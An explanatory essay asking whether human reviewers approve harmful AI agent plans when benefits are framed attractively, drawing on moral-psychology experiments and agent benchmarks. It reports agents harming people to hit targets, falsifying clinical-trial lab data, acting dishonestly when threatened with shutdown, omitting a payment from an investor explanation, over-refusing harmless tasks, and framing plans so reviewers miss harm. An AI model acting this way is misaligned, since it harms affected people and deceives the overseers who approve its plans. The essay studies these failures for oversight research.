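# Do human overseers approve harmful AI plans when the promised results look good?

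## What it means to approve an AI's plan, and four ways a harmful one gets through

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as reading files, querying databases, sending messages and running code. Some of these steps are hard to undo, so organisations often have a person, called an overseer or reviewer, approve, reject or rate what the agent proposes to do. In plan-level oversight, the overseer judges the whole plan before the agent begins it.

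Some plans promise a real benefit but harm someone in the process. Moral psychology, the study of how people judge right and wrong, and research on how people use advice from machines both bear on whether reviewers approve such plans. Experiments in these fields mostly measure how much people blame a machine, whether they find its choice permissible, or how far they follow its advice. None of these measures requires participants to sign off on a plan, as real reviewers do. Developers can also use reviewers' approvals to train the agent.

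### How a plan reaches the reviewer

Someone gives an AI agent a goal, often with a numerical target. The agent looks through the records and tools it can access, compares ways to meet the target, and writes a plan for the one it chooses, including the steps and expected results. It then waits for a reviewer to approve the plan. Many coding agents have a planning mode like this, in which the agent may read the user's files but may not change them until the user accepts the plan. The reviewer often sees little besides the written plan, and the agent has chosen which side effects to mention and which alternatives to leave out.

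Take an invented example. A hospital manager asks a scheduling AI to shorten waits in the emergency department. The AI proposes to postpone follow-up scans for 400 low-risk patients, which frees the scanners for emergencies. It forecasts that emergency waits will fall by 30% and that two of the 400 will get a late diagnosis. With the results first, the plan might read:

> Emergency waits will fall by 30%. Moving follow-up scans for 400 low-risk patients to a later date will free the scanners. Two late diagnoses are likely.

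With the harm first:

> Two patients are likely to be diagnosed late, because follow-up scans for 400 low-risk patients will be postponed. This frees the scanners, and emergency waits will fall by 30%.

The facts are the same in both versions. Outcome framing means describing a plan by its expected good results and keeping the harm in the background. It can go much further than the first version does. Two in 400 is 0.5%, so the AI could truthfully write that 99.5% of the postponed patients will have no late diagnosis.

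"Harmful" here means only that the plan leaves some people worse off, not that the reviewer should reject it. A careful doctor might approve it because long emergency waits hurt patients too.

The hospital could instead have someone approve each action as it comes up. That reviewer would see 400 rebookings, each moving one low-risk patient to a later date, and would find no reason to stop any of them. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for agents that operate computers, targets this kind of case, where each step looks plausible and only the combination causes harm. A list of permitted actions does not help much either. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates a permission, which decides whether an action can take effect, from an obligation, which specifies how the agent should use that permission. For example, an agent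 with permission to edit records can still write a false record.

Or the hospital could let the AI go ahead and rate the finished work. The rater would have real waiting times instead of a forecast, but the late diagnoses might not surface until a year later, and people might never connect them to the schedule. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) similarly criticizes the general benchmarks developers use to compare agents for counting a run as a success if the agent reached the goal, whatever methods it used.

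Reviewing the plan lets one person see all the steps before anyone is harmed. But everything in the plan is a prediction, so the reviewer has to judge whether the predictions are accurate as well as whether the plan is ethical. The agent may also depart from the plan afterwards.

### Four routes to approval

A reviewer could end up approving the hospital plan in four quite different ways.

- *Justified harm.* The reviewer sees the two late diagnoses, sets them against the shorter waits and decides that the trade is worth it.
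- *Deference.* The reviewer sees them and has doubts, but assumes the AI has better data and follows it anyway.
- *Missed harm.* The reviewer skims the plan, takes in the 30% and never registers the late diagnoses.
- *False forecast.* The reviewer reads everything with care and believes numbers that are wrong. Perhaps the true figure is twenty late diagnoses, or waits will fall by only 5%.

The four routes call for different remedies. Printing the harm in larger type may help a reviewer who would have missed it, but it won't change the decision of one who thinks the benefits justify the harm. Any of the four routes could produce a high approval rate in real use, so a hospital can't tell from the rate alone which remedy it needs.

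A simple relation keeps noticing apart from objecting:

P(harmful plan passes) = 1 − P(notice) × P(object | notice)

The last term is the probability that a reviewer who has noticed the harm will object. The relation assumes that an objection stops the plan and that nobody who missed the harm blocks the plan for another reason.

Suppose 100 reviewers read the hospital plan, 60 notice the late diagnoses, and half of those 60 object. The plan passes with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Of the 70 approvals, 40 come from reviewers who missed the harm and 30 from reviewers who noticed it, say 18 who thought the trade fair and 12 who deferred to the AI. If the hospital now moves the harm to the top of the page and 90 reviewers notice it, the probability falls to 0.55. Better display alone cannot bring the probability below 0.5, because half of the reviewers who notice the harm still approve.

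A false forecast has no separate term because it acts through the terms for noticing the harm and objecting to it. If the AI understates the harm, fewer reviewers notice it, and if the AI exaggerates the benefit, fewer of those who notice will object. Wording could also affect both terms, since a plan that presents its results first might hide the harm from some readers and make it seem justified by the benefit to others.

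### When the reviewer sees the harm

Moral psychologists have studied justified harm mainly through sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Both actions kill one person and save five, but most people accept turning the switch and far fewer accept the push. Philippa Foot wrote the original trolley case in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed these two versions.

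One common explanation is that the man on the bridge is the means of rescue, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect. Another is that pushing someone takes direct physical force. On both accounts the hospital plan is closer to the switch case, because it would work without the late diagnoses and involves no physical force against patients. The plan differs from both dilemmas because the harm is a probability, and neither the AI nor the reviewer knows which two patients will suffer it.

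Outcome-based reviewers judge an act by its results. Philosophers call this reasoning consequentialist, and utilitarian when the aim is the greatest total welfare. These reviewers want to know how much suffering the shorter waits prevent, and might vote differently if the forecast were twenty late diagnoses. Rule-based, or deontological, reviewers judge an act by duties and prohibitions, whatever its results. They might hold that the hospital owes each patient the scan a doctor ordered and may not give it to someone else. But they could also approve the plan because they think the duty to emergency patients comes first, so a yes or no alone doesn't show which kind of reasoning a reviewer used.

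Researchers also differ in what they ask people to rate. *Permissibility* is whether the agent may do the act, and *wrongness* is how bad the act is. *Blame* is a judgment of the agent, and depends on what the agent knew, intended and could have done instead. *Trust* is willingness to rely on the agent next time. Someone could find the hospital plan permissible and still trust the AI less for proposing it.

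People's reactions to machines do diverge in this way. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) reviews experiments in which people blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash, but feel less outrage when a machine discriminates than when a human does. When a semi-autonomous car and its driver both fail to avoid a crash, people typically put most of the blame on the driver. The review also cites evidence on what people demand of machines in advance. In a representative German sample, people believed that human experts get 20–30% of predictions about loan defaults or reoffending wrong, and wanted machines to err less than 10% of the time.

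Approval, like those advance demands, comes before any harm, whereas people assign blame once they know what happened. A participant who heavily blames the scheduling AI for two late diagnoses might still have approved the plan the month before.

### Whether agents propose such plans

This matters mainly if AI agents sometimes propose harmful plans with attractive results. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether they do. In each scenario, the model plays a manager with an operational goal and chooses between an option that reaches the goal but harms people and a safe option that performs worse. In a farm example, the harmful option finishes the harvest 10% faster but causes sprains and minor cuts in 15% of implementations, while the safe option injures nobody but leaves 10% of the crops in the field.

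The scenarios span eleven domains, from agriculture to insurance, and cover physical, economic, emotional and legal harm. The researchers varied the size of the harm (5% or 15%) and of the benefit (10% or 50%). They also added pressures that real managers face: the harm is small and hard to trace, competitors already do the same, and the model may lose its job if it misses the target. The main set holds 1,428 of these scenarios and 1,012 controls in which only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture are damaged. The controls test whether a model is overcautious, for example by refusing to scratch a chair to reach its goal.

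Three language models wrote the scenarios, so the researchers had 25 people check a subset. On a seven-point scale, where 1 meant that the goal-reaching option was much more harmful to humans and 4 was neutral, the human-harm scenarios averaged 2.9 and the controls 4.0. Their average realism ratings were 4.0 and 3.4 out of 5, respectively. Simhi and colleagues then limited the main set to the domains and harm types that people had rated as clearly harmful. The annotators did not say which option they would choose or approve. Their ratings show that people can see the harm in these plans when asked to look for it. In the formula, this is evidence about P(notice) under ideal conditions, but not about P(object | notice).

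The models, which the researchers tested in August and September 2025, split between recklessness and overcaution:

| Model | Avoided harming people | Reached the goal when only objects were at risk | Avoided harming people after a prompt to put the goal first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 21% | 97% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 87% | 44% | 76% |
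| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% | 90% |

The last column shows the results with an added instruction to achieve the goal because "nothing else matters". When asked the same question as the annotators, the models rated the harm much as people did, so ignorance does not explain their harmful choices. GPT-4o, Gemini and the Qwen models chose harm more often when the promised gain was 50% than when it was 10%.

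Forcing an agent to choose between two options may exaggerate how often it would come up with the harmful one unaided. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) tested one older model, Qwen2.5-32B, on the same conflicts in several forms, from a one-letter answer to a simulated mailbox. The more of the conflict the model had to discover by itself, the less often it took the harmful action. In many runs it never reached a decision either way, and most of the drop was not due to refusal.

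ManagerBench's published scores end with those 2025 tests, but newer agents have faced similar conflicts with more freedom to act. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025, later updated with 2026 models) put agents in 40 simulated workplaces, 19 of them in healthcare and drug trials. Each agent had a performance target, a set of rules and a working computer. In one scenario, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. The model MiniMax-M2.7 decided that the other 25 lab results were probably "data entry errors" and overwrote them with passing values.

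Across twelve models, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, with GPT-5.5 at 21.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 43.8%. AI judges scored the runs, without human checks. When the researchers later had the models judge the record, most of those that had broken the rules called most of their own violations unethical. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports results from several benchmarks that show the same gap between recognising a violation and refraining from it.

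Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested a related situation, in which an agent at work learns of a threat to itself or its goals, such as a planned shutdown, and comes across a dishonest way to respond. Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved harmfully in 62.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 4.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0.2%. When both the threat and the opportunity were removed, no model behaved harmfully in more than 1.3% of runs. Circumstances also affected behaviour in Qi and colleagues' experiments, which gave seven open-weight models (models anyone can download) a normal tool and a risky one that the instructions warned against. In 18 of 21 comparisons, models used the risky tool more often when the normal one had failed permanently than when it would work on a retry. A scheduling AI is in a similar position when its hospital has no spare scanners.

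No single percentage from these tests measures how dangerous a model is. GPT-5.5 looks five times worse on the performance-target scenarios than on AM-Bench, while Gemini 3.1 Pro looks better on them. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) likewise found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models in different orders. The tests do show that several current agents will choose a harmful way to reach a legitimate goal, even without a malicious user. No one reviewed the agents' plans before they acted, so the tests don't show how the agents would have described their intentions to a reviewer.

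*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of what agents overlook or leave out. It gave newer models ordinary office requests with a hidden way to hurt someone, such as booking a meeting about an employee's poor performance on a calendar the whole company can read. GPT-6 Astra avoided harm in all five attempts on 72.7% of the tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%. The agents did not have to choose between finishing the task and avoiding harm, since a discreet calendar entry would have worked just as well. But an agent that does not see the problem with the calendar cannot mention it in a plan, so the reviewer would have to find it unaided.

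An AI can also omit facts that are in plain view. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.5 worked for the founder of a failing start-up. An investor questioned the final payout before confirming the transfer. The founder told the agent to keep its reply short and friendly, and the agent attributed the gap to ordinary closing costs without mentioning a $35,000 payment to the founder that it had seen in the accounts. The researchers were looking for such failures, so the case shows that they can happen but is little evidence of how often they do.

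*MemeEconomy* (2026) counts how often models acknowledge harm, though in an unusual setting, a simulated market where agents choose internet memes to earn points. When models judged 92 memes one by one, they called 81 of them harmful. Under economic pressure in the market, they acknowledged harm for only 49 of the same memes. Agents that chose more harmful memes also lost points. A reviewer who relied on the agents' own accounts would often have read nothing about the harm, and would have weighed any harm the agents did mention against a profit they never made.

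## The view that people allow machines to cause harm for a better result

Tests such as ManagerBench found that several AI agents will harm people to reach a target. Whether a reviewer objects may depend on whether people hold machines to the same moral standard as each other. One view in moral psychology is that people expect a machine to choose the option with the best total result, and accept the harm this involves more readily than they would from a person. If so, reviewers at the invented hospital would object less to postponing 400 scans when the scheduling AI proposed it than when a human manager did, and P(object | notice) in the formula would be lower for a machine's plan.

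Two research groups produced most of the evidence for this view. The psychologist Bertram Malle, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz and their colleagues reported in 2015 that people expected a robot, more than a human, to take an action that "sacrifices one person for the good of many". César Hidalgo, Diana Orghian and colleagues, in *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), compared Americans' reactions to human and machine actions in more than 80 experiments. They concluded that "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes". If both groups are right, the promise of good results should raise approval of a machine's plan more than approval of a person's.

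### The runaway mine train

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, were the first to compare how people judge a human and a robot in the same dilemma. Their two online experiments had 316 participants in total. The story, which the group reused with small changes for years, is a version of the switch dilemma. A repairman, or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", is inspecting the rail switches in a coal mine and sees four miners in a train that has lost its brakes and steering. If the train stays on its track, it will hit a wall and kill all four. Switching it to a side rail will slow it down and save them, but kill a single miner working there with a headset on.

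The researchers asked about permissibility, wrongness and blame. In the first experiment, 73.5% of participants thought it permissible for the robot to switch the train, compared with 65.4% for the repairman. Only 127 people took part in that comparison, and Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) found that the eight-point gap could easily be chance when they reanalysed the data for *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*.

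Judgments of wrongness and blame differed more clearly between the robot and the human. Far fewer people called the sacrifice morally wrong when the robot made it, according to the summary in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*. People also blamed the human much more for switching the train than for doing nothing, while they blamed the robot almost as much for doing nothing as for switching. This difference is called the action-inaction asymmetry, and in some later studies people blamed the robot more for doing nothing than for making the sacrifice.

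### Later tests of the asymmetry

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2016), in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, repeated the mine-train story with 633 Americans and then ran a variant with 423 more. In the variant, the agent can stop the train by opening a chute, which drops a heavy cart onto the tracks and kills one worker. Komatsu and colleagues later gave the switch story to about 500 people in Japan, and the chute story to 712 people in Japan and 422 in the United States. Participants gave their blame ratings on a slider, and higher numbers mean more blame:

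| Experiment | Human sacrificed one | Human did nothing | Robot sacrificed one | Robot did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, switch, 2016 | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| US, chute, 2016 | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Japan, switch, 2021 | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| US and Japan, chute, 2021 | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

In the 2016 results, people blamed the robot about half as much as the human for killing the one worker, which looks like permission to cause harm. But by 2021, people blamed the robot and the human about equally for the sacrifice, and the robot more for doing nothing.

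Part of the change may come from which participants the researchers counted. In each study, some participants rejected the idea of blaming a machine at all, for example because they thought it only follows its programming. Many of them set the slider to zero, which lowers the robot's average blame score whatever the robot did. The 2016 averages include these people, but the 2021 averages leave them out. A low blame score therefore doesn't always mean that someone thinks the robot did nothing wrong.

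Between those two experiments in 2016, the researchers ran another with 941 people that failed to replicate the asymmetry. Participants blamed every agent more for acting than for doing nothing. The gap was 18.1 points for the human and 13.4 for the robot, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The best estimate comes from Komatsu and colleagues' summary of a longer series of American studies by Scheutz and Malle, which had more than 3,000 participants. The average asymmetry was d = 0.25, where d is the size of a difference divided by the typical spread of people's answers. Researchers usually call 0.2 small. People blamed humans and robots differently only when the agent did nothing. In their replications of the 2015 experiment, Scheutz and Malle also found no difference between what people thought a human and a robot should do.

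The comparison with Japan shows a similar pattern of blame. In both stories, Japanese participants blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. American participants leaned the same way in the chute story, but the difference was too small to be significant on its own. The gap was largest among people who had called the sacrifice permissible and then learned that the agent had not made it. They blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human, with little difference between the countries.

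Permissibility varied by country. In the chute story, 50.6% of Japanese participants allowed the robot to make the sacrifice, and 39.7% allowed the human to. Americans judged the two almost the same, with 54.8% allowing it for the robot and 56.8% for the human. So there is some evidence that people apply a more permissive rule to machines, but it comes mainly from Japan.

### Appearance and wording

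The main purpose of the 2016 studies was to find out what kind of robot people had in mind. An artist drew a boxy mechanical robot, a humanoid robot, a human repairman and a stationary AI that watches the mine through cameras. The text described the two robots identically, but only the mechanical one produced the asymmetry. People blamed the humanoid robot and the AI much as they blamed the human, more for the sacrifice than for doing nothing.

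In 2016, Malle and Scheutz suspected that most people had no clear picture of an "AI" and fell back on general ideas of right and wrong. People who now use AI every day may picture it differently. Still, a scheduling agent is software without a body, so its closest match in these experiments is the stationary AI, which people gave no special permission to cause harm.

A robot's appearance can also make people judge its choices more harshly. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023) showed 624 people realistic full-body pictures of a human or one of four robots and asked them to judge decisions in harsher dilemmas, such as the footbridge case. Participants condemned outcome-based choices more when a creepy-looking robot made them than when a human or a pleasant-looking robot did. This effect disappeared when participants saw only a symbolic drawing of the agent's face.

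A small change of wording affected people's judgments, and this effect matters more for written plans. Half of the participants in the first 2016 experiment read that the agent had to decide whether to "switch the train onto the side rail", and the other half read "direct the train toward the single miner". Both groups had the same facts, including the death of the miner. People judged the mechanical robot differently from the human only when they read the first wording.

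If that result also holds for plans, any leniency towards machines may depend on wording that draws little attention to the victim. "Move follow-up scans to a later date" resembles the switch wording, while "delay the scans of patients who may have cancer" would be closer to the wording that stresses the victim. The evidence is thin, though. The researchers reported that stressing the victim had also removed the asymmetry in other studies in their laboratory, but in the failed replication the asymmetry did not appear even with the neutral wording.

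### When the difference disappears or reverses

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2019) found nearly the opposite result with a military dilemma. Its three studies were based on the film *Eye in the Sky*. Commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but then a child enters the blast zone. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI must decide whether to launch the missile or cancel the strike.

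In the first study, which recruited 720 people, 15% thought the pilot was wrong to launch and 26% thought the pilot was wrong to cancel. For the two machines, more people thought launching was wrong (28%) than cancelling (20%). The blame ratings followed the same pattern. People were a little less willing to excuse a machine than a pilot for endangering the child, and more willing to excuse it for cancelling.

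In the next two studies, the researchers asked participants what the agent should do before telling them what it did. About 83% wanted the AI to launch the strike, 80% wanted the drone to, and 83% wanted the pilot to. Large majorities thus accepted a serious risk to a child in return for stopping an attack, which is the clearest evidence in the series that people will endorse a harmful act in advance for its result. But it made no difference whether a human or a machine would carry out the strike, so the findings do not support the idea that people relax their standards for machines.

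Other studies have found that people judge humans and machines alike, or judge machines more harshly. In the third experiment of *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants rated an AI's decision to divert the trolley as less permissible and more blameworthy than a human's, according to PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*. They rated the two similarly in the footbridge dilemma. The three studies in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that people blamed whoever broke a norm, whether human or machine.

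### Judging machines by the harm they cause

Hidalgo and colleagues studied a range of scenarios beyond dilemmas, such as traffic accidents, biased hiring and plagiarism. Participants rated how harmful, intentional and morally wrong each action was. The researchers then estimated how much the harm and intention ratings each contributed to the wrongness rating.

A follow-up makes the method easier to see. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, gave nine scenarios, most of them from the book, to 625 people in Britain. The main character was always called Alice, and was either a human or a machine. With all ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, the model was:

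wrongness = a + b × harm + c × intention + d × (harm × intention)

| | a | b (harm) | c (intention) | d (harm × intention) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Alice | 0.161 | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.226 |
| Machine Alice | 0.199 | 0.334 | 0.216 | 0.158 |

People judge machines more by the harm they cause and humans more by their intentions. For an accident, where intention is zero, each unit of harm adds 0.334 to the wrongness of a machine's action and 0.204 to that of a human's. People tend to excuse a human completely for an accident, as Hidalgo told City Journal in *Man Judging Machine*, but they still blame a machine for the damage. Hidalgo (2021) reports in *Trusting machines versus humans. We must understand the difference* that, in cases of physical harm, people also saw the same action as more harmful when a machine performed it.

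This finding differs from the one about the mine train, although writers often cite the two together as evidence that people judge machines in a utilitarian way. In the mine train case, a good outcome means four lives saved for one lost. Hidalgo's model uses "outcome" to mean harm and has no term for benefits. Someone who judged the scheduling AI by this equation would react more strongly to the two late diagnoses than if a human manager had caused them by accident. The equation doesn't show whether shorter emergency waits would make up for the late diagnoses.

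The follow-up also tested why people judge machines this way. Its authors changed a few words in the description of the machine, so that it seemed more or less capable of *agency* (planning and acting) and of *experience* (feeling things such as pain or guilt). Perceived experience made no reliable difference. Perceived agency did. The paper's equations give these wrongness scores for an action with a harm rating of 0.8:

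| | Accident (intention 0) | Deliberate act (intention 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Machine with high agency | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Machine with low agency | 0.50 | 0.68 |

People judge the low-agency machine most harshly after an accident and least harshly after a deliberate act. They judge the high-agency machine about as they judge the human in both cases. An AI agent that investigates a problem, compares options and writes a plan probably seems high in agency. If so, reviewers would judge it much as they judge a colleague, and the special standard for machines would mostly apply to simpler machines.

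### Why people might judge machines differently

Malle's group has proposed two explanations for the asymmetry. The first is that people expect machines to calculate. In the 2016 paper, Malle and Scheutz suggested that the drawing of a mechanical robot made people think of something rational, without guilt or a reputation to protect. People would see no excuse for such a machine to let four people die in order to avoid killing one.

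The second explanation is that people sympathize more easily with a human than with a robot. They can easily imagine standing at the switch, horrified at the thought of killing someone, so they understand why a human might freeze. They find it harder to imagine a robot's reasons and are less willing to excuse it. Komatsu and colleagues describe this as a difference in how easily people simulate and justify the decision.

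These explanations predict different results. If people want machines to calculate, they should say in advance that a robot may, or must, make the sacrifice when a human need not, and they should blame the robot less for making it. If people fail to sympathise with a hesitant robot, they can apply the same rules to both, and only the blame they assign for doing nothing should differ. The results of the American replications fit the second pattern. The Japanese permissibility results fit the first explanation better, so that explanation may hold in some places.

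The missile studies suggest that sympathy for humans depends on the situation too. Participants seemed to see the pilot as part of a chain of command, with good reason to follow an approved order and little excuse for defying it. When the story gave the pilot full authority to decide, the extra blame for cancelling fell from more than 20 points to 8.5. When the researchers removed most uses of the word "autonomous" from the drone's description, blame for the drone and the pilot no longer differed significantly. In both the mine and missile stories, people may find justifications for the human that they don't think of for the machine.

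### From blame to approval

The permissibility question is closer to approval than the blame question is, because people assign blame only after the act. Participants in the Japanese and American comparisons answered the permissibility question before they learned what the agent did.

Their answers give a rough idea of how many people would object. In the 2015 and 2021 experiments, between 50.6% and 73.5% of participants said it was permissible for the robot to sacrifice one person. If everyone else would have blocked it, P(object | notice) would be between about 0.27 and 0.49 for the robot and between about 0.35 and 0.60 for the human. Depending on the comparison, acceptance was between 11 percentage points higher and 2 points lower for the robot than for the human. Most of the acceptance came from the chance to save four lives by sacrificing one, and the decision-maker being a machine added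 little.

Even this measure does not show approval, because the participants were bystanders who would not have to answer for what the robot did. The story also leaves out the people who built the robot, although a 2026 repeat of the mine-train case included its programmers. And someone who thinks a machine is allowed to make such a choice can still dislike relying on it, since people often distrust advisors who accept harm to one person to benefit others.

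In the mine-train story, the results are also certain. The train will kill the four miners unless the agent switches it, so people can accept the sacrifice without trusting anyone's forecast. If switching still kills the one miner for certain but saves the four only with probability p, the expected number of deaths is 1 + 4 × (1 − p), compared with 4 if the agent does nothing. Switching then has the better expected result only when p is above 0.25. A reviewer who cares only about results therefore needs to know p, and in an AI's plan that number usually comes from the AI.

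One scenario in the British follow-up does include a gamble. Alice is responsible for a town of 10,000 people as a tsunami approaches. She can save half for certain or try to evacuate everyone with a 50% chance of success, so the expected number of survivors is the same. She tries to save everyone and fails. Participants rated her only after the disaster, when a reasonable gamble and a reckless one may look alike. A reviewer would have had to decide before the outcome was known.

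Dilemmas also restrict the options, usually to a sacrifice or doing nothing. *Innocence over utilitarianism*, a series of experiments with 3,752 people, notes that people expect robots to be utilitarian specifically when the alternative is inaction. To remove that alternative, it used a rescue case in which a robot could save either one innocent victim or the two people who had caused the accident. Participants judged the robot more favourably when it saved the innocent victim. They cared about who deserved help as well as how many survived, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that machines should produce the best total outcome.

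The hospital's reviewer has more choices than either story allows, such as asking the AI to postpone fewer scans, leave out patients with worrying symptoms or find another way to free the scanners. If people are less patient with machines that hold back, reviewers may become irritated with an AI that keeps proposing small, cautious improvements while the emergency department stays full. None of these experiments offered participants a cautious plan that they could reject.

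## The view that people distrust machines that trade harm for results

A person can expect a machine to sacrifice one life for several and still object when it does. If people do object, reviewers would judge an AI's harmful plan more strictly than the same plan from a colleague. P(object | notice) would then be higher when the scheduling AI proposed postponing the 400 scans than when a hospital manager did. Researchers have asked people whether machines should make such decisions at all, how much they trust an advisor who recommends a sacrifice, and whether a particular decision was right.

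### Machines as decision-makers

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, reported nine studies with online participants in the United States and Canada, usually about 240 per study. In most of them, participants read about a decision and rated whether it was appropriate for a human, or for a machine, to be the one making it. Ratings ran from 1 to 5, and higher numbers mean more acceptable:

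| Decision | Result that participants read | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | None | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | None | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Missile strike on a terrorist | The terrorist survives and four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky surgery on a child | The child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

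In the driving and parole studies, participants might have rated the machine lower because they assumed it would decide badly. In the surgery and missile studies, participants knew what the machine had decided and how things turned out, and they still preferred the human. In the surgery story, a boy will probably be paralysed unless he has an operation that carries a 5% risk of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents.

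One study compared the failed missile strike with a successful one, which killed the terrorist and slightly injured a few civilians. Success raised the average rating across the human officer and the machine from 2.37 to 3.08. Averaged across both outcomes, the officer scored 3.53 and the machine 1.90, and this gap did not differ significantly between success and failure. A good result therefore made the machine more acceptable, but still less acceptable than a person. The missile strike is also the closest of these cases to the hospital plan, because some people bear the harm and others get the benefit, whereas in the surgery story the same child bears the risk and would get the benefit.

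Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion to the kind of mind people see in a machine. Participants in the parole study rated the computer 2.73 out of 5 for agency (thinking and planning) and 1.20 for experience (feeling), while they rated a human parole board 3.88 and 3.70. These perceptions statistically accounted for part of the gap in acceptability between the two. The evidence that the perceptions cause the gap is weaker. When the researchers gave the computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, participants credited it with more feeling but were no more willing to let it decide.

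Two further studies are more relevant to oversight, where a human has the final say. In one, 100 people chose who should decide about the boy's operation. Four chose the computer, 32 the doctor, and 64 the doctor with the computer's advice. Most of those who did not want the computer to decide alone were therefore willing to let it advise.

The other study varied the success rates. When the doctor and the computer both succeeded 75% of the time, only 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. But people who rated only one decision-maker were no more willing to accept a computer with a 95% success rate than one with 75%, even though they also read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. A reviewer who gets a single plan to approve or reject also judges only one option, so a promise of 30% shorter waits may do less to overcome an aversion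 to the AI than it would in a choice between the AI and a person.

### Advisors who recommend a sacrifice

People also tend to trust other people less for endorsing harm to some in order to help others. In experiments that Jim Everett and colleagues published in 2016, participants put more trust in someone who refused to push a man off a footbridge to save others than in someone willing to push him. This showed in their ratings and in a game where they had to rely on the other player. They were less distrustful of someone willing to push if that person had found the decision very difficult. A later study of 23,000 people in 22 countries found that political leaders lost trust when they endorsed harming some people for the greater good during the pandemic. One explanation is that a person who follows a rule against harming others seems a safer partner than one who weighs the harms and benefits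 each time.

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, tested whether this also happens to AI. They ran four studies with 2,604 people in Britain and preregistered their analyses. In the first study, 1,008 participants read dilemmas, gave their own answers, and then saw advice from either human experts or AI advisors. Some advisors recommended the sacrifice for the greater good, and others rejected it on the grounds that killing is wrong.

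In half of the dilemmas, the victim was used as a means to save others, as in the footbridge case. In one of these, people hiding from soldiers can survive only if someone smothers a crying baby. In the other half, the death was a side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas from a room with several patients to a room with one. Participants trusted advisors less for recommending a sacrifice when the victim was a means, but more when the death was a side effect.

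Much of this pattern arose because people trusted advisors who shared their opinion. About 70% of participants favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect cases, compared with 42% in the means cases. After controlling for agreement, the researchers found that advisors who recommended the sacrifice lost some trust in both kinds of case, but agreement predicted trust much more strongly than the type of advice did. Because the late diagnoses in the hospital plan are a side effect, many reviewers might favour the same trade and therefore trust the AI more for proposing it.

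Participants trusted the AI advisors less than the human ones even when the advice was the same. They were less willing to rely on the AI for other issues, and said they would blame someone more for following its advice. Among participants who agreed with their advisor, those advised by an AI were less confident that they would agree with it next time. Still, trust ratings for the AI tended to be above the middle of the scale, so "distrust" here mostly means less trust than in a human advisor.

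Recommending a sacrifice did not reduce trust in the AI more than trust in the human. In the first study, trust in both fell by similar amounts. The second study, with 1,030 people, compared the means cases with dilemmas about helping strangers, such as whether to donate to a malaria charity or help buy a guide dog for a child at the local school. After controlling for agreement, recommending a sacrifice in the means cases reduced trust in the human more than in the AI. Recommending help for strangers did not reduce trust.

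The second study also asked how surprising the advice was. The answers showed that people expected more utilitarian advice from an AI and more rule-based advice from a human. The last study tested this expectation without labelling the advisors. Its 377 participants read about a man who can stop a bomb only by killing a random colleague, which would save five others. In one variant the person deciding is a woman, and in another about 1,000 people are in danger. Participants then compared four advisors:

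- one always recommended killing the colleague;
- one always rejected it;
- one recommended it only when it would save 1,000 people;
- one recommended it only when a woman had to decide.

People most trusted the advisor who always rejected the killing and least trusted the one who reacted to the woman. They trusted the other two about equally. When asked which of the four was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% picked the one who always recommended killing. In the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, Everett says that trust depends on an AI's accuracy and on whether people are comfortable with its moral reasoning.

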